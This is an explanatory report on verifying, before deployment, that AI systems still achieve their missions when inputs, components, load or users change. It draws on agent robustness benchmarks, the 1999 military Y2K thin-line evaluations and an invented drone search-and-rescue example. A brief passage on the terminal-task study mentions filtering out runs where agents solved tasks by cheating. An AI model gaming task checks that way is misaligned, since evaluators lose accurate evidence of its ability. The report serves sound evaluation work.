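# Verifying before deployment that AI systems still perform their missions under changed conditions

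## What has to be verified, and what counts as a changed condition

Pre-deployment verification means gathering evidence, before an AI system goes into use, that it will do the job its users need. The system usually includes one or more models, the ordinary software around them, data links, outside services, and the people who supply its inputs and act on its outputs. Most systems reach release with some record of success from a laboratory, a pilot or an earlier version in service, but they will be used under different conditions. The light may be worse, the users may be less patient, or a supplier may have updated the model. Verifiers therefore need evidence that the system will also work under the new conditions.

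Repeating the old tests shows only that the system still performs under the old conditions, and nobody can test every new one. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats comprehensive testing as no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict, small changes in input can alter them, and developers change the configuration so often that testers struggle to generalise from any one result. Verification therefore consists largely of choosing which changes to test and inferring from the results how the system will perform under the others.

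### The basic terms

Suppose a group of clinics screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can end in blindness. A nurse photographs the eye, software uploads the image, a model grades it, and a doctor sees the patients whose images the model flags. The *mission* is the result the whole system must deliver to its users, stated so that anyone can tell success from failure. Here, it might be that every patient with treatable disease sees a doctor within two weeks. A *component* is one part of the chain, such as the camera or the grading model. The *assembled system* is all the components and their operators, connected and configured as the clinics will use them. Even with a very accurate grading model, the assembled system can fail its mission if the upload loses images or nobody at the appointment desk reads the flags. How well component results predict the performance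 of the assembled system is a separate problem.

How much of the chain a test must include depends on the AI's role in it. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes an AI element inside a larger program, such as a route planner, from an independent system that people operate through a fixed interface and from a "joint cognitive system", in which neither the human nor the machine could achieve the result alone. The committee considered joint systems the hardest to test because they can fail through subtle mismatches between human and computer that are hard for testers to anticipate or simulate.

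A *changed condition* is any difference between the circumstances in which the system has been shown to work and those in which people will use it, including changes to the system's own parts. To measure the effect of a change, testers need a *baseline run*, which is a run of the same mission under the old conditions. Without one, they can't tell whether a failure under the new conditions came from the change or whether the task was already too hard. A *mission path* is the smallest chain of components, links and people that carries out one mission. *Coverage* is the share of a declared set of conditions, combinations, interfaces or mission paths that the tests have exercised. Clinics that have tested twelve of the fifteen camera models on their list have 80% coverage of that list, but no evidence about cameras that aren't on it. The list comes from the *operating envelope*, the declared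 range of conditions in which the system should work.

Engineers also separate *verification*, the check that a system meets its stated requirements, from *validation*, the check that it serves its purpose. The grading model might meet an accuracy requirement on a reference set of photographs and still be useless in a clinic where the photographs come out too dark. People often call both checks "verification", and both are needed to show that a system still performs its mission.

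Military testers make a related distinction between developmental and operational testing. According to the National Academies, developmental testing supports design and verifies technical specifications, while operational testing measures whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system in its planned environment. For aircraft, these were traditionally two phases that did not overlap. The committee thought that this division fails for AI because deployed models need retraining and retesting as conditions change. It called it "a certainty" that these models will encounter conditions absent from their training data.

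The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testers to evaluate the model together with the other components and the people around it. They must also hold test data that the developers have never seen, including examples unlike the training data. The manual exempts generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature, so it does not yet cover the language-model agents that now attract much of the research. The case for operational testing applies to all types of model, though. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with operational performance.

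### Five kinds of changed condition

Inputs or surroundings can differ from those of the earlier tests. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audits classifiers that sort real news from fake. When the test articles covered topics absent from the training data, the selected model's F1 score (which combines the share of its alarms that are right with the share of cases it catches) fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067.

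Conditions can change because someone replaces or updates a component. In an example from *Experience Rot* (2026), a scheduling service renames a field from "attendees" to "guests" without announcing it. An agent (a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools) that has done the task before still fills in the old field, even though it receives the new definition. Out-of-date experience lowered the success rate to 23%, while agents new to the task mostly succeeded. Developers routinely make such changes. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) lists renaming parameters, revising descriptions and adding tools, none of which alters what a tool does.

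Increased load can change a system's answers as well as delay them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set their models to choose the most probable output every time, where the provider allowed it. They list several remaining causes of variation, including the size of the batches in which a server processes requests, which depends on how many other people are using the server.

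A supporting service can fail. To simulate this, the same Princeton group injected faults, including failed log-ins and tool-call errors, into the agents' tools with a fixed probability of 0.2. A robust agent retries or finds another way to get the result.

Users or tasks can change even when every machine stays the same. One customer may write "cancel my subscription" and another "end my plan", and an agent that handles only one of these wordings is not ready for public use.

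A single event often belongs under several of these headings. In *Pairing Bayesian Methods and Systems Theory*, Wach, Krometis and colleagues (2022) ran the same image-recognition software with two drones, one with a 5-megapixel camera and the other with a 21-megapixel camera. The drones were side by side, facing the same street at the same time of day, yet their pictures were visibly different. A team that records a change of camera only as new hardware will check that the camera connects, but may never check whether the recognition software still works on the new pictures.

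### Why a good score on familiar data does not settle the matter

The ordinary test of a machine-learning model sets aside a random part of the available data, trains on the rest and scores the model on the part set aside. In symbols, training picks a predictor *f* with a low expected loss

R_P(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P,

where P is the distribution behind the training data and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The score on the held-out data estimates R_P(*f*). If the data in use follow some other distribution P′, the estimate has no direct bearing on them. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the further point that writing down a distribution for future use does not make future users conform to it. Somebody has to argue, from facts about the setting, that the test resembles the use.

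The fake-news audit shows how a high score can mislead. Average precision fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475, much less than F1 did. Because average precision does not depend on the classifier's cut-off between real and fake, this suggests that the model could still rank articles fairly well. The problem was largely the cut-off, which suited the old mix of articles. Resetting it would require labelled articles from the new topics, which a team about to deploy does not usually have.

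D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that two models with equal scores on familiar data can lose different amounts of performance on other data. They call a training pipeline *underspecified* when it can return many predictors with nearly the same R_P. Ordinary testing cannot distinguish among those predictors, so arbitrary details of the training run determine which one the team gets.

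The group used *stress tests*, evaluations on inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour, to expose the differences. A stress test may compare performance across subgroups within the data, measure average performance on data that differ from the training data in a known way, or alter single examples to check whether the output changes when it should not.

Their clearest experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on the same data with the same code. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting values and the order of the data. On the ordinary test they scored almost the same, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. The wider spread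 was the new finding, since a fall in average accuracy was already expected in 2020. A copy's score on the ordinary test also did little to predict how it would compare with the others on the corrupted images. A larger classifier trained on far more data, which averaged 86.2% on the ordinary test, showed the same pattern.

The group repeated the exercise with ten retina-grading models that differed only in the random start of their last stage of training. Performance varied more between the models on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test (one-sided p = 0.007), a comparison that accounted for the new camera's small sample of 287 images. For two of the models, the group also plotted predicted against observed rates of disease, and the curves nearly coincided for the four familiar camera types but diverged for the new one. A parallel test across skin types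 gave weaker evidence, which the group labelled exploratory. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes both medical pipelines as research precursors.

A team preparing a release can apply test evidence only to the trained model it tested, not to the training recipe. If the team retrains with the same code and data, it has a new component, and the old stress-test results no longer apply, even if the new model gets the same score. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers should likewise consider that repeated training on the same inputs may yield different models.

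That work is now history as far as the models are concerned. A recent study of changed conditions, closer to the idea of a mission, comes from Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*. Their subjects are agents that type commands into a computer to reach a stated result, which a script then checks. The group built pairs of tasks in which the instruction and the success criterion stay fixed while the environment changes:

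1. A strong model, GPT-5.5, attempts the original task several times.
2. An analysis of those attempts lists what the strategies took for granted, for example that a certain folder accepts new files.
3. The pipeline alters the environment so that one such assumption fails.
4. A pair survives only if the original reference solution now fails, an adapted one works, and GPT-5.5 solves the changed task at least once without cheating.

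This gave 345 evaluation pairs from three sets of tasks. Seven models made five attempts at each version of each task. On the largest set, which had 140 pairs, the average success rate fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. On the other two, it fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts on the largest and smallest sets.

| Model | Endless Terminals, original | Endless Terminals, changed | Terminal-Bench 2, original | Terminal-Bench 2, changed |
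|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 88.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 75.9 | 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 73.8 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 66.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 28.0 | 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 6.9 |

A buyer who compared GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks would choose GPT-5.4-mini, which scored almost 13 points lower than Kimi-2.6 once the environment changed. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 lost fewer points than GPT-5.4-mini (14.3 against 29.3), but it kept only a third of its successes, while GPT-5.4-mini kept about three fifths. A test report should give the scores before and after the change, since the difference alone can make a weak system look better than it is.

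When the instruction stated exactly what had changed, the models recovered an average of 71.7% of the lost performance on the largest set. Telling a system about an update therefore helps, but it does not replace a test. Noticing a change also does not ensure that a model adapts to it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised the change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%.

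These figures do not estimate how often an ordinary software update breaks an agent, because every change in the set had to make a previously working solution fail. GPT-5.5 also built the tasks and judged the runs, and the filter removed changed tasks that it could never solve, which probably inflates its score. The paper limits its claims to single, curated changes in terminal tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton found much smaller losses from technical changes. They ran 15 models on two sets of tasks, general assistance and customer service, then repeated the runs with tool faults, reformatted interfaces and reworded requests. They divided each new accuracy by the baseline accuracy. Most models stayed close to their baseline under faults and interface changes. Rewording reduced accuracy more, by amounts that varied widely between models. The two studies can be reconciled because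 Rabanser and colleagues applied generic disturbances, some of which may never have affected anything the agent relied on, whereas Singh and colleagues aimed each change at a known assumption and confirmed that between 90.7% and 99.0% of runs encountered the change. A small loss is therefore reassuring only when the testers can show that the change reached something the mission depends on.

Newer models still have this problem. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-6-Sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash by changing the rules of a task partway through. Accuracy dropped immediately, and no model fully recovered. GPT-6-Sol recognised the change in about 48% of cases and Gemini-3.8-Flash in about 64%.

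### The order of the work

A team begins by stating the mission, tracing how the system carries it out and declaring the conditions under which it must still succeed. It then measures how much of that range its tests cover and works out what tests of single components can and cannot show. Next, the team runs exercises in stages, from isolated parts to supervised use in the real setting. It includes baseline runs for comparison and enough repetitions to tell a real loss of performance from ordinary variation between runs. Any claims the evidence still doesn't support are gaps, and the team must decide whether to close each one by repair, further testing or restricting use. Finally, a named authority decides whether to deploy the system, deploy it with restrictions or refuse deployment, and sets the date or event after which the evidence expires.

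## A fully documented programme: the military Year 2000 evaluations of 1999

The US military carried out almost all of these steps in 1999, on systems that contained no AI. Many computers stored only the last two digits of the year and would read "00" as 1900 when the year 2000 (Y2K) arrived. Some could also miss 29 February 2000. Thomas (2017) explains in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that some programmers knew that years ending a century are usually not leap years but overlooked the exception for those divisible by 400. According to DVIDS's *Y2K*, a Defense Department news story, 18 months of tests found almost as many leap-year faults as turn-of-the-year faults.

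The armed services first tested their systems one at a time and certified those that passed as "Y2K compliant". GAO's *Defense Computers* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, records that in August 1998 the Secretary of Defense then ordered the combatant commands to check whether they could still perform their missions once the date changed. These commands direct operations in a region or in a field such as space. Officials called the exercises operational evaluations.

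The certificates alone were not enough to be sure that systems were compliant. The National Academies' *Managing ICT Risk*, a chapter of a 2007 study of the Air Force, quotes a manufacturer's warning that its products would not be compliant unless the rest of the customer's computer was too. During a two-day test at Keesler Air Force Base in Mississippi, supposedly compliant systems showed date faults.

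### From a long task list to fifteen thin lines

The fullest account comes from South Korea, where the Combined Forces Command directs American and South Korean troops in a crisis. Brown, Fisher and colleagues (2000), who were members of the evaluation team, describe the evaluation in *Using the Lessons of Y2K to Improve Information Systems Architecture*.

The evaluators started from the military's standard lists of missions and found far more tasks than they had time or money to test. Where another organisation had already evaluated the same mission, task and systems, they cut back their own testing. Staff officers and representatives of the component forces then picked the most significant tasks and removed duplicates. This left 15 tasks that every component accepted as critical, in seven areas: command and control, airspace coordination, intelligence, artillery counterfire, deliberate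 targeting, the distribution of tasking orders, and missile defence.

For each task, the team traced the mission path, which the military called a *thin line*. It ran from one end user to another, so a soldier's report had to reach headquarters and the resulting order had to get back to the field. The 15 thin lines depended on 33 information systems.

Thin lines also gave the military a workable way to rank its systems, which simpler labels had not. In the National Research Council's *Managing ICT Complexity* (2007), another chapter of the Air Force study, an official recalls that units dropped the label "mission critical" when it brought extra deadlines and reclaimed it when it brought money. An official at the command responsible for air transport said that the only distinction with any practical effect was whether a system belonged to a thin line. That status is harder to manipulate because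 somebody has to show which task would stop without the system.

The team could not tell from a list of 33 systems where to look for errors. So many organisations owned parts of the network that no single person knew the full configuration behind any task, and team members often had to trace the connections themselves from machine to machine. They then drew a *bit path*, a diagram showing the exact route of each message through every component and the points where somebody should capture a copy. Brown and colleagues print a fictionalised example in which target nominations and orders pass between a Korean army headquarters, air force centres, the combined headquarters, a support base and a US Navy ship. It has five capture points, some where messages leave and others where they arrive. If a message leaves one point intact and reaches the next one damaged, the fault lies between them.

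The team then merged the activity on all 15 lines into one script of 253 timed steps. Testing the lines together meant that the systems were used almost simultaneously, as they would be in a real crisis. One pass through the script took three hours.

### Nine days with the clocks advanced

The exercise began on 7 September 1999 and used 11 sites, one of them a ship at sea.

| Day | Work |
|---|---|
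| 1 | Check the configuration; rehearse the collection and analysis of data |
| 2 | Run the script under current dates to set a baseline |
| 3–5 | Advance the clocks and run the script twice for each of three midnights |
| 6 | Decide what needs retesting; prepare satellite communications equipment |
| 7–8 | Run a shorter test of alternative links to the Navy and part of missile defence |
| 9 | Reset every clock; have operators log on and work normally |

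The tests simulated three midnights, at the start of 1 January, 29 February and 1 March 2000. On a typical test morning, the systems' regular operators set their clocks to 23:30, and simulated midnight came at 09:00 local time. These operators knew the systems well enough to recognise an odd result. Specially trained data collectors worked beside them, a control staff kept the sites synchronised, and an analysis cell checked the data as it arrived.

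Where a test might have disturbed the real defence of South Korea, the teams ran it on parallel "shadow" systems instead of the live equipment. That was prudent, but a result from a shadow system applies to the live one only if the two have the same configuration.

At each capture point the collectors saved the screen, printed it or photographed it. The ten full runs of the script yielded 2,820 of these captured outputs, which the team called products, containing 4,797 smaller items such as emails and data files. Analysts judged whether each product was complete, accurate and on time, and compared performance after each midnight with the baseline. An 11-digit file name recorded the place, the thin line, the scheduled time, the direction of the message and the run, so analysts could find the same message in different runs. The teams also put every date-sensitive device through nine checks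 from the Joint Staff, the Pentagon's central military staff.

The schedule for the shorter test includes a control, a baseline run after a clock change to 23:30 on 13 September, so that the systems also cross an ordinary midnight. Without this run, the team might have blamed the year 2000 for a fault that occurred every night.

The evaluation involved more than 200 people, about 50 of them in control, data collection and analysis. Planning and execution took over 199 person-months and cost over $6.61 million, or roughly $440,000 for each of the 15 tasks. Much of that work went into finding out what the command already had. Nobody had documented its architecture in such detail before, and Brown and colleagues count the resulting record among the main benefits. The command later used the method in its regular exercises, where observers who were already present also collected the data.

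### How an evaluation can cover less than its verdict

GAO, an external auditor, examined a similar exercise from March 1999, in which US Space Command tested whether it could still track objects in orbit and warn of threats to satellites. The command fully met 16 of the 21 requirements that GAO drew from the Joint Staff's guidance, and partly met the other five.

The command's thin line contained 50 systems, of which the exercise included 29. Six of the systems left out handled communications, and the command assumed that they would work. It stated this assumption in its plan but did not mention it when reporting that it could perform its critical tasks with no significant effect on readiness. For one of the 29 systems, the command had verified only the relevant application, although the computer it ran on and the other programs on that computer could still fail.

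The records had weaknesses too. Somebody changed a system after the baseline without the test director's permission, and the change contributed to a serious failure. A military review later concluded that this had not materially affected readiness. Operators were supposed to show that the intelligence systems could process a set number of transactions within a time limit, but they documented only a fifth of the transactions because, officials said, printing the screens took too long. The command amended its report and included the missing communications systems in other tests.

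Some organisations had done much less testing. Nextgov's *Pentagon Bungled Y2K Planning, According to Newly Declassified Docs* (2015) reports a finding that the Joint Command and Control Warfare Center had not tested 21 of its 36 mission-critical systems.

### What the evaluations found across the department

*Update on the Year 2000 (Y2K)*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), gives the overall figures. The department had identified 2,107 mission-critical systems, and the Joint Staff put 452 of them on its master list of thin-line systems. Some of these had no date functions and the department already trusted several others, which left 358 for the commands to evaluate. The services and agencies dealt with the rest.

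The evaluations detected 34 hard failures and 8 soft ones. A hard failure has an obvious harmful effect, such as a shutdown or false data on the screen. A soft failure is not immediately visible and may take hours or days to appear. These totals are approximate. GAO's list of exercises for Space Command and its sister command for North American air defence contains 6 hard and 10 soft failures, while DOT&E reports 5 hard and 6 soft for the same two commands. One list may have counted a recurring fault more than once.

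Some failures occurred in systems that had already been certified. In others, two systems each worked as intended but could not exchange data correctly after the date change. This second kind of fault is the strongest argument for testing the whole thin line, because testing either system alone would not have revealed it. The consequences ranged from a wrong date on a fax to incorrectly transmitted data or imagery.

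Many of the problems were unrelated to the year 2000. Offices had installed different versions of the same program and could no longer communicate fully with one another. Some systems malfunctioned every midnight, and nobody had noticed. One command rehearsed a fallback plan that relied on satellite terminals and radios. The equipment had been in storage or switched off for so long, in some cases for several years, that none of the alternative communications worked. A review of the written plan alone would not have revealed this. The command needed several days to get parts.

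The commands nevertheless found that they could perform their critical missions, usually by switching to another system or a manual procedure when something failed. Space Command reported itself "mission ready" after all 16 of its evaluations, including those with hard failures. It could do so because the evaluations judged the mission, which could still succeed without a component if people had a working substitute. Since the verdicts depended on these substitutes, the substitutes needed testing too. DOT&E lists eight hard failures and one soft failure on which the department took "no action", a category that included systems awaiting replacement and faults with no good fix.

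### The ground station that failed at midnight

Shortly before the new year, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre said that the department had tested its systems and that each had "a fully validated backup" (Computerworld, *US military says it Y2K ready*). At 7 p.m. in Washington on 31 December, midnight Greenwich time, a computer system failed at a ground station of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the spy satellites. Hamre did not name the agency in public, but *In One of Few Problems, Link to Spy Satellite Fails* (Myers, 2000) identified it and reported the time of the failure.

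The primary account comes from three press briefings. At the first, the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000) of 1 January, Hamre said that the satellites had remained under control but that the ground station could not process their data for two to three hours. He said the department had checked all its systems but could not fully test all of them in their operational configuration. He suspected that the problem lay in the satellites' positions at midnight on 31 December, which a test in advance can't reproduce.

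By the Department of Defense briefing of 4 January, Hamre had a different explanation. The system ran continuously and had no independent duplicate, so engineers had tested it in segments. Each segment worked, but the fault appeared when engineers combined them. A reporter asked why they had not used the backup procedure for a complete test, and Hamre replied that the backup relied on the same components.

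Kenneth Bacon, the Department of Defense spokesman, gave more detail at a briefing on 13 January, saying that the fault lay in the Y2K repair itself. Engineers had tested each section of the repair but not the whole from end to end, because that would have meant stopping the system. They therefore missed that one section was incompatible with another, and the thin-line evaluations were designed to check such connections. Bacon called the decision not to run an end-to-end test a mistake, though he would not say whether a planned outage would have been better.

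Staff restored about half the system's capability by hand that evening and raised it to around 90% over the next two days. Normal operation resumed late on Sunday, 2 January. Press accounts disagree on how long the outage lasted, partly because some counted only the total loss and others counted the whole period of reduced service. Murray (2000), in *Defense*, counted the whole period and reported three days.

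The department judged the operational effect insignificant because other systems covered the gap. At the last briefing a reporter objected that nobody could know the value of data they had never seen, and Bacon again pointed to the other sources of intelligence. However, Inside Defense (2000), relying partly on unnamed sources, reported that the failure affected the processing of data from five satellites, and that the agency had never before sustained manual operation for more than one satellite over a prolonged period. Hamre had said that staff had planned and rehearsed the backup procedures. Both accounts can be true if the rehearsals were short or limited to one satellite.

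### Did the quiet rollover prove that the work was necessary?

Very little else went wrong. On 1 January a reporter asked Hamre whether the United States had overreacted, since countries that had done far less also seemed to be fine. He answered that the department could not have tolerated failures and that the investment was necessary.

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) put American spending at about $100 billion and judged it justified. The committee was somewhat surprised by the calm abroad and offered four possible reasons: outsiders had known little about how far other countries depended on computers, late repairs had achieved more than outsiders realised, multinational companies had helped to prepare their host countries, and contingency plans had worked better than expected. The committee also doubted the official record, because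 reliable news services had reported many incidents in 32 countries that reported none to the international coordination centre. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, told the Senate that people abroad had kept quiet out of embarrassment, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

Thomas rejects the view that the problem was a myth. The online essay *Y2K* quotes his reply to the argument that unprepared countries also had little trouble. He says latecomers benefited from the early spenders. Suppliers had by then corrected their products, and automated tools had cut the price of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few cents. This is plausible, but it makes the dispute hard to settle by comparing countries, because those that spent little still benefited from what others had spent. Thomas also had a stake in the matter, having led Deloitte & Touche's Y2K consulting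 business. The Senate committee and the Pentagon's test office were also judging efforts they had taken part in.

Better evidence comes from tests of systems that had not yet been repaired. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its assembly plants to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down, and nobody could get in or out. Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 10% used dates, and that 4% of those, or about three controllers, had faults. Even a few faults could matter, because Kraft would have had to stop any production process it could no longer monitor. John Koskinen, who led the federal effort, claimed much more broadly in UPI's *Major Y2K problems remain spotty, minor* (2000) that telecommunications and financial systems would not have functioned without the work. The tests support his claim only for the systems they covered.

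They also don't justify every dollar spent. By late 1999, analysts expected 0.001% of embedded chips to fail, down from forecasts of 2–3% about a year earlier. The Air Force had meanwhile adopted an approach that tolerated almost no risk. Its bases received inquiries about refrigerators and sprinklers, and one unit checked whether a Toyota Land Cruiser was compliant. The case for the programme is therefore strong where tests exposed faults in systems that a mission depended on, but weak where staff checked equipment regardless of its role in a mission. The lack of trouble on New Year's Eve doesn't show which checks were necessary.

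### One change, on a known date

Unlike most teams testing AI systems, the evaluators faced a single change, knew when it would come, and could reproduce most of it by setting a clock. *Y2K*, which commends the episode as a model for work on AI alignment, points out that owners could see what would happen if they did nothing. The problem also had an end date and did not adapt to the repairs. Singh and colleagues had to construct a separate change for each task they gave their AI agents, and a team preparing a real release may not know which changes are coming.

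Setting the clock did not recreate everything, as Hamre's remark about satellite positions shows. Success was also sometimes hard to define. The most common American definitions of compliance required a system to process dates "accurately", but the National Research Council notes that this left unclear whether a wrong answer counted as a failure or only a breakdown did. Once testers had settled that, they could check a date against a calendar, whereas judging whether an AI agent has handled a customer's complaint properly takes more interpretation.

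The Year 2000 evaluations also needed less repetition. The Korean team ran its script twice across each midnight. Two runs can reveal a good deal about date arithmetic, because a program normally makes the same error each time it processes the same date. Staged exercises for AI systems need more runs, because an agent can succeed twice and fail on the third attempt under the same conditions.

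## Stating the mission, its path and the conditions it must survive

The evaluators in South Korea could start from the military's standard lists of missions. A team releasing an AI system usually has no such list and must draw up its own, and what it puts on that list limits what every later test can show.

### An invented example: drones that search for missing walkers

The following case is invented, including all its figures. A regional rescue service sends out drones to look for missing walkers. A route planner chooses the flight path. An image-recognition model on board, the person detector, marks shapes that may be people. A radio link carries the marked images to a ground station, where a language-model agent writes a report. A human coordinator checks the report before directing the rescue team. The service worked well for one summer over lowland fields and woods, and its managers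 now want to use it in the mountains in winter.

The mission is a correct position reported within ten minutes. The team expects four factors to vary from one search to the next.

| Factor | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Day | Dusk | Night |
| Precipitation | None | Rain | Snow |
| Radio link | Full | Degraded | Interrupted |
| Simultaneous searches | 1 | 5 | 20 |

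Most searches in the summer record took place at the first level of every factor, so lowland searches under those conditions serve as the baseline. The levels of the factors can be combined in 81 ways. Nearly every winter search will involve steep ground and cold, so the team lists these separately as fixed conditions that every winter test must reproduce.

### A result that two observers would score alike

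The mission statement specifies a result and deliberately leaves the means open, because the Department of Defense's AI guidebook treats the use of AI as a design choice, which a capability requirement should not prescribe. But the statement doesn't specify when the ten minutes begin or how accurate a position must be, so two people watching the same search could disagree about whether it succeeded.

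The Korean analysts had asked whether each message was complete, accurate and on time. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, list similar criteria for military headquarters: accurate and complete information, and decisions within the required time. The drone team defines its own measures:

- **Completeness:** the report gives the position, the time of the sighting, the number of people seen and a picture.
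- **Accuracy:** the position lies within 20 metres of the walker, and the number of people is right.
- **Timeliness:** the rescue team receives a position confirmed by the coordinator within ten minutes of the order to search.

A search succeeds only if it meets all three measures. It fails if the coordinator first sends rescuers to the wrong place, even if a correct position arrives in time. The team still records the measures separately, because a late report and a wrong one need different fixes.

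In summer the service had allowed an error of 50 metres, since a rescuer that far away in a field can usually see or hear the walker. In the mountains, 50 metres may separate the top of a cliff from its foot. After tightening the limit, the team must rescore the summer searches against it, because otherwise the stricter limit alone would make the winter service look worse.

Engineers can easily specify too much or too little. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) illustrates both mistakes with a robot arm that must pick up a tool while avoiding other objects. Engineers who try to prescribe every detail may write rules that conflict, such as "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool". They may also list the objects to avoid, and the list will omit whatever somebody later leaves in the workspace. Engineers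 who delete everything that seems untestable keep only a general aim, which is not enough for the designer to work from.

A usable requirement specifies the result and the circumstances but not the method. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) sets several such requirements for driverless vehicles. In town and country driving, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If an obstacle hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. A tester can stage both situations on a track and measure the result.

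### An absolute threshold or a comparison

The team must also decide how often the service has to succeed. It could set an absolute threshold, such as success in 90% of searches, or require the service to succeed at least as often as some baseline.

Requirements that compare a machine's performance with people's are hard to test. The Department of Defense warns that a requirement such as "detects targets as well as humans" doesn't specify whether the machine must match the best person or the average one, or whether it must match people at their peak or over time. Human performance varies especially widely on the kinds of tasks people give to AI.

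Whether the drones still perform their mission also depends on what they are compared with. Suppose their success rate falls from 96% in summer to 91% in winter. The service still passes a 90% threshold, but its margin has shrunk from six percentage points to one. At a winter rate of 70%, it would fail the threshold but might still find more walkers within ten minutes than a ground party wading through snow. Rescuers need to know how far they can rely on a report, so the team makes the absolute threshold its condition for release and publishes the summer rate for comparison. To claim an advantage over ground parties as well, the team must specify which parties and have them search for the same volunteers on the same terrain.

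The European Commission combines the two approaches. It defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer must show that the driverless vehicle does not increase the risk overall or in any safety-relevant scenario, so a good average can't compensate for higher risk at junctions, for example. In a footnote, the Commission uses accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars to suggest an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it.

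### Which missions to leave out

The rescue service's drones also carry blankets and photograph avalanche debris for the road authority. The team leaves both missions out of its tests because the only consequence of a failed delivery or a poor photograph is usually another flight. This is reasonable as long as the team states in the release decision that nobody has tested these uses in winter.

The stated mission covers only the reporting of positions, but in summer coordinators got into the habit of crossing an area off the map when the drone reported nothing. If they keep doing this in winter, a detector that misses half of all walkers in snow would send searchers away from areas where people may still be. The team must either add "confirm that an area is empty" as a second mission, with its own measures and tests, or forbid coordinators to rule out an area because the drone reported nothing.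 It chooses the ban for the first winter.

### Tracing the path and recording the versions

Next, the team follows one search from the order to the rescue party, much as the 1999 evaluators traced their thin lines. This reveals steps that the short description of the service left out.

| Step on the path | What it passes on | What the team records |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator orders the search | Area and last known position | Instructions, training, hours on shift |
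| Route planner | Flight path | Software version, terrain map |
| Camera and person detector | Marked images | Camera, model version, alarm cut-off |
| Position software | Map coordinates for each mark | Software version, assumptions about the ground |
| Radio link | Images and coordinates | Radio, antenna, firmware |
| Language-model agent | Written report | Model version, instructions, tools, stored memory |
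| Coordinator confirms the report | Position for the rescue party | Screen layout, number of open searches |

Nobody includes the position software in their first sketch, but without it the detector's output is only a mark on a picture. The coordinator appears twice and does different work each time. If the agent runs on a supplier's servers, the ground station needs an internet connection as well as a radio.

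The European Commission requires a similar inventory for driverless vehicles. Manufacturers must list every unit of the driving system and the other vehicle systems, outside hardware and software, and remote support that it needs. They must also diagram the connections and the signals each one carries, and give the working range of each input and its effect on the vehicle's behaviour. The working ranges are especially useful when conditions change, because they show which component will receive values it has never handled.

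Each unit must also be identifiable by version. If somebody can update the software without replacing a label or part, the software itself must identify its version. This rule makes sense for any AI system because a spreadsheet of versions shows what somebody intended to install, which may differ from what is running.

A version number isn't enough to identify the language-model agent. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps memories between tasks can change its behaviour even when nobody has changed the model or the code. The test evidence would then go out of date while the configuration records still showed the same system. The drone team therefore saves a copy of the agent's memory with every test and starts comparable runs from the same copy. It also needs some runs with the memory as full as it would be after a winter's work, because the coordinators will be using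 an agent with accumulated memories.

### How automated driving writes an operating envelope

Once the team has settled the mission and its path, it declares the operating envelope. This practice is well developed in automated driving, where engineers call the envelope the *operational design domain* (ODD).

The entry *operational design domain* in an international transport vocabulary gives the example of a feature that drives only on fully access-controlled freeways, in low-speed traffic, in fair weather and on roads with good lane markings and no construction work. This tells a buyer roughly what to expect, but a tester would still need a figure for "low-speed" and a definition of "fair". The international standard *Road Vehicles* sets requirements for a hierarchical classification of operating conditions and for the format of a definition that uses it. The hierarchy helps a writer move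 from a broad heading such as weather to a specific limit, and notice any headings left empty.

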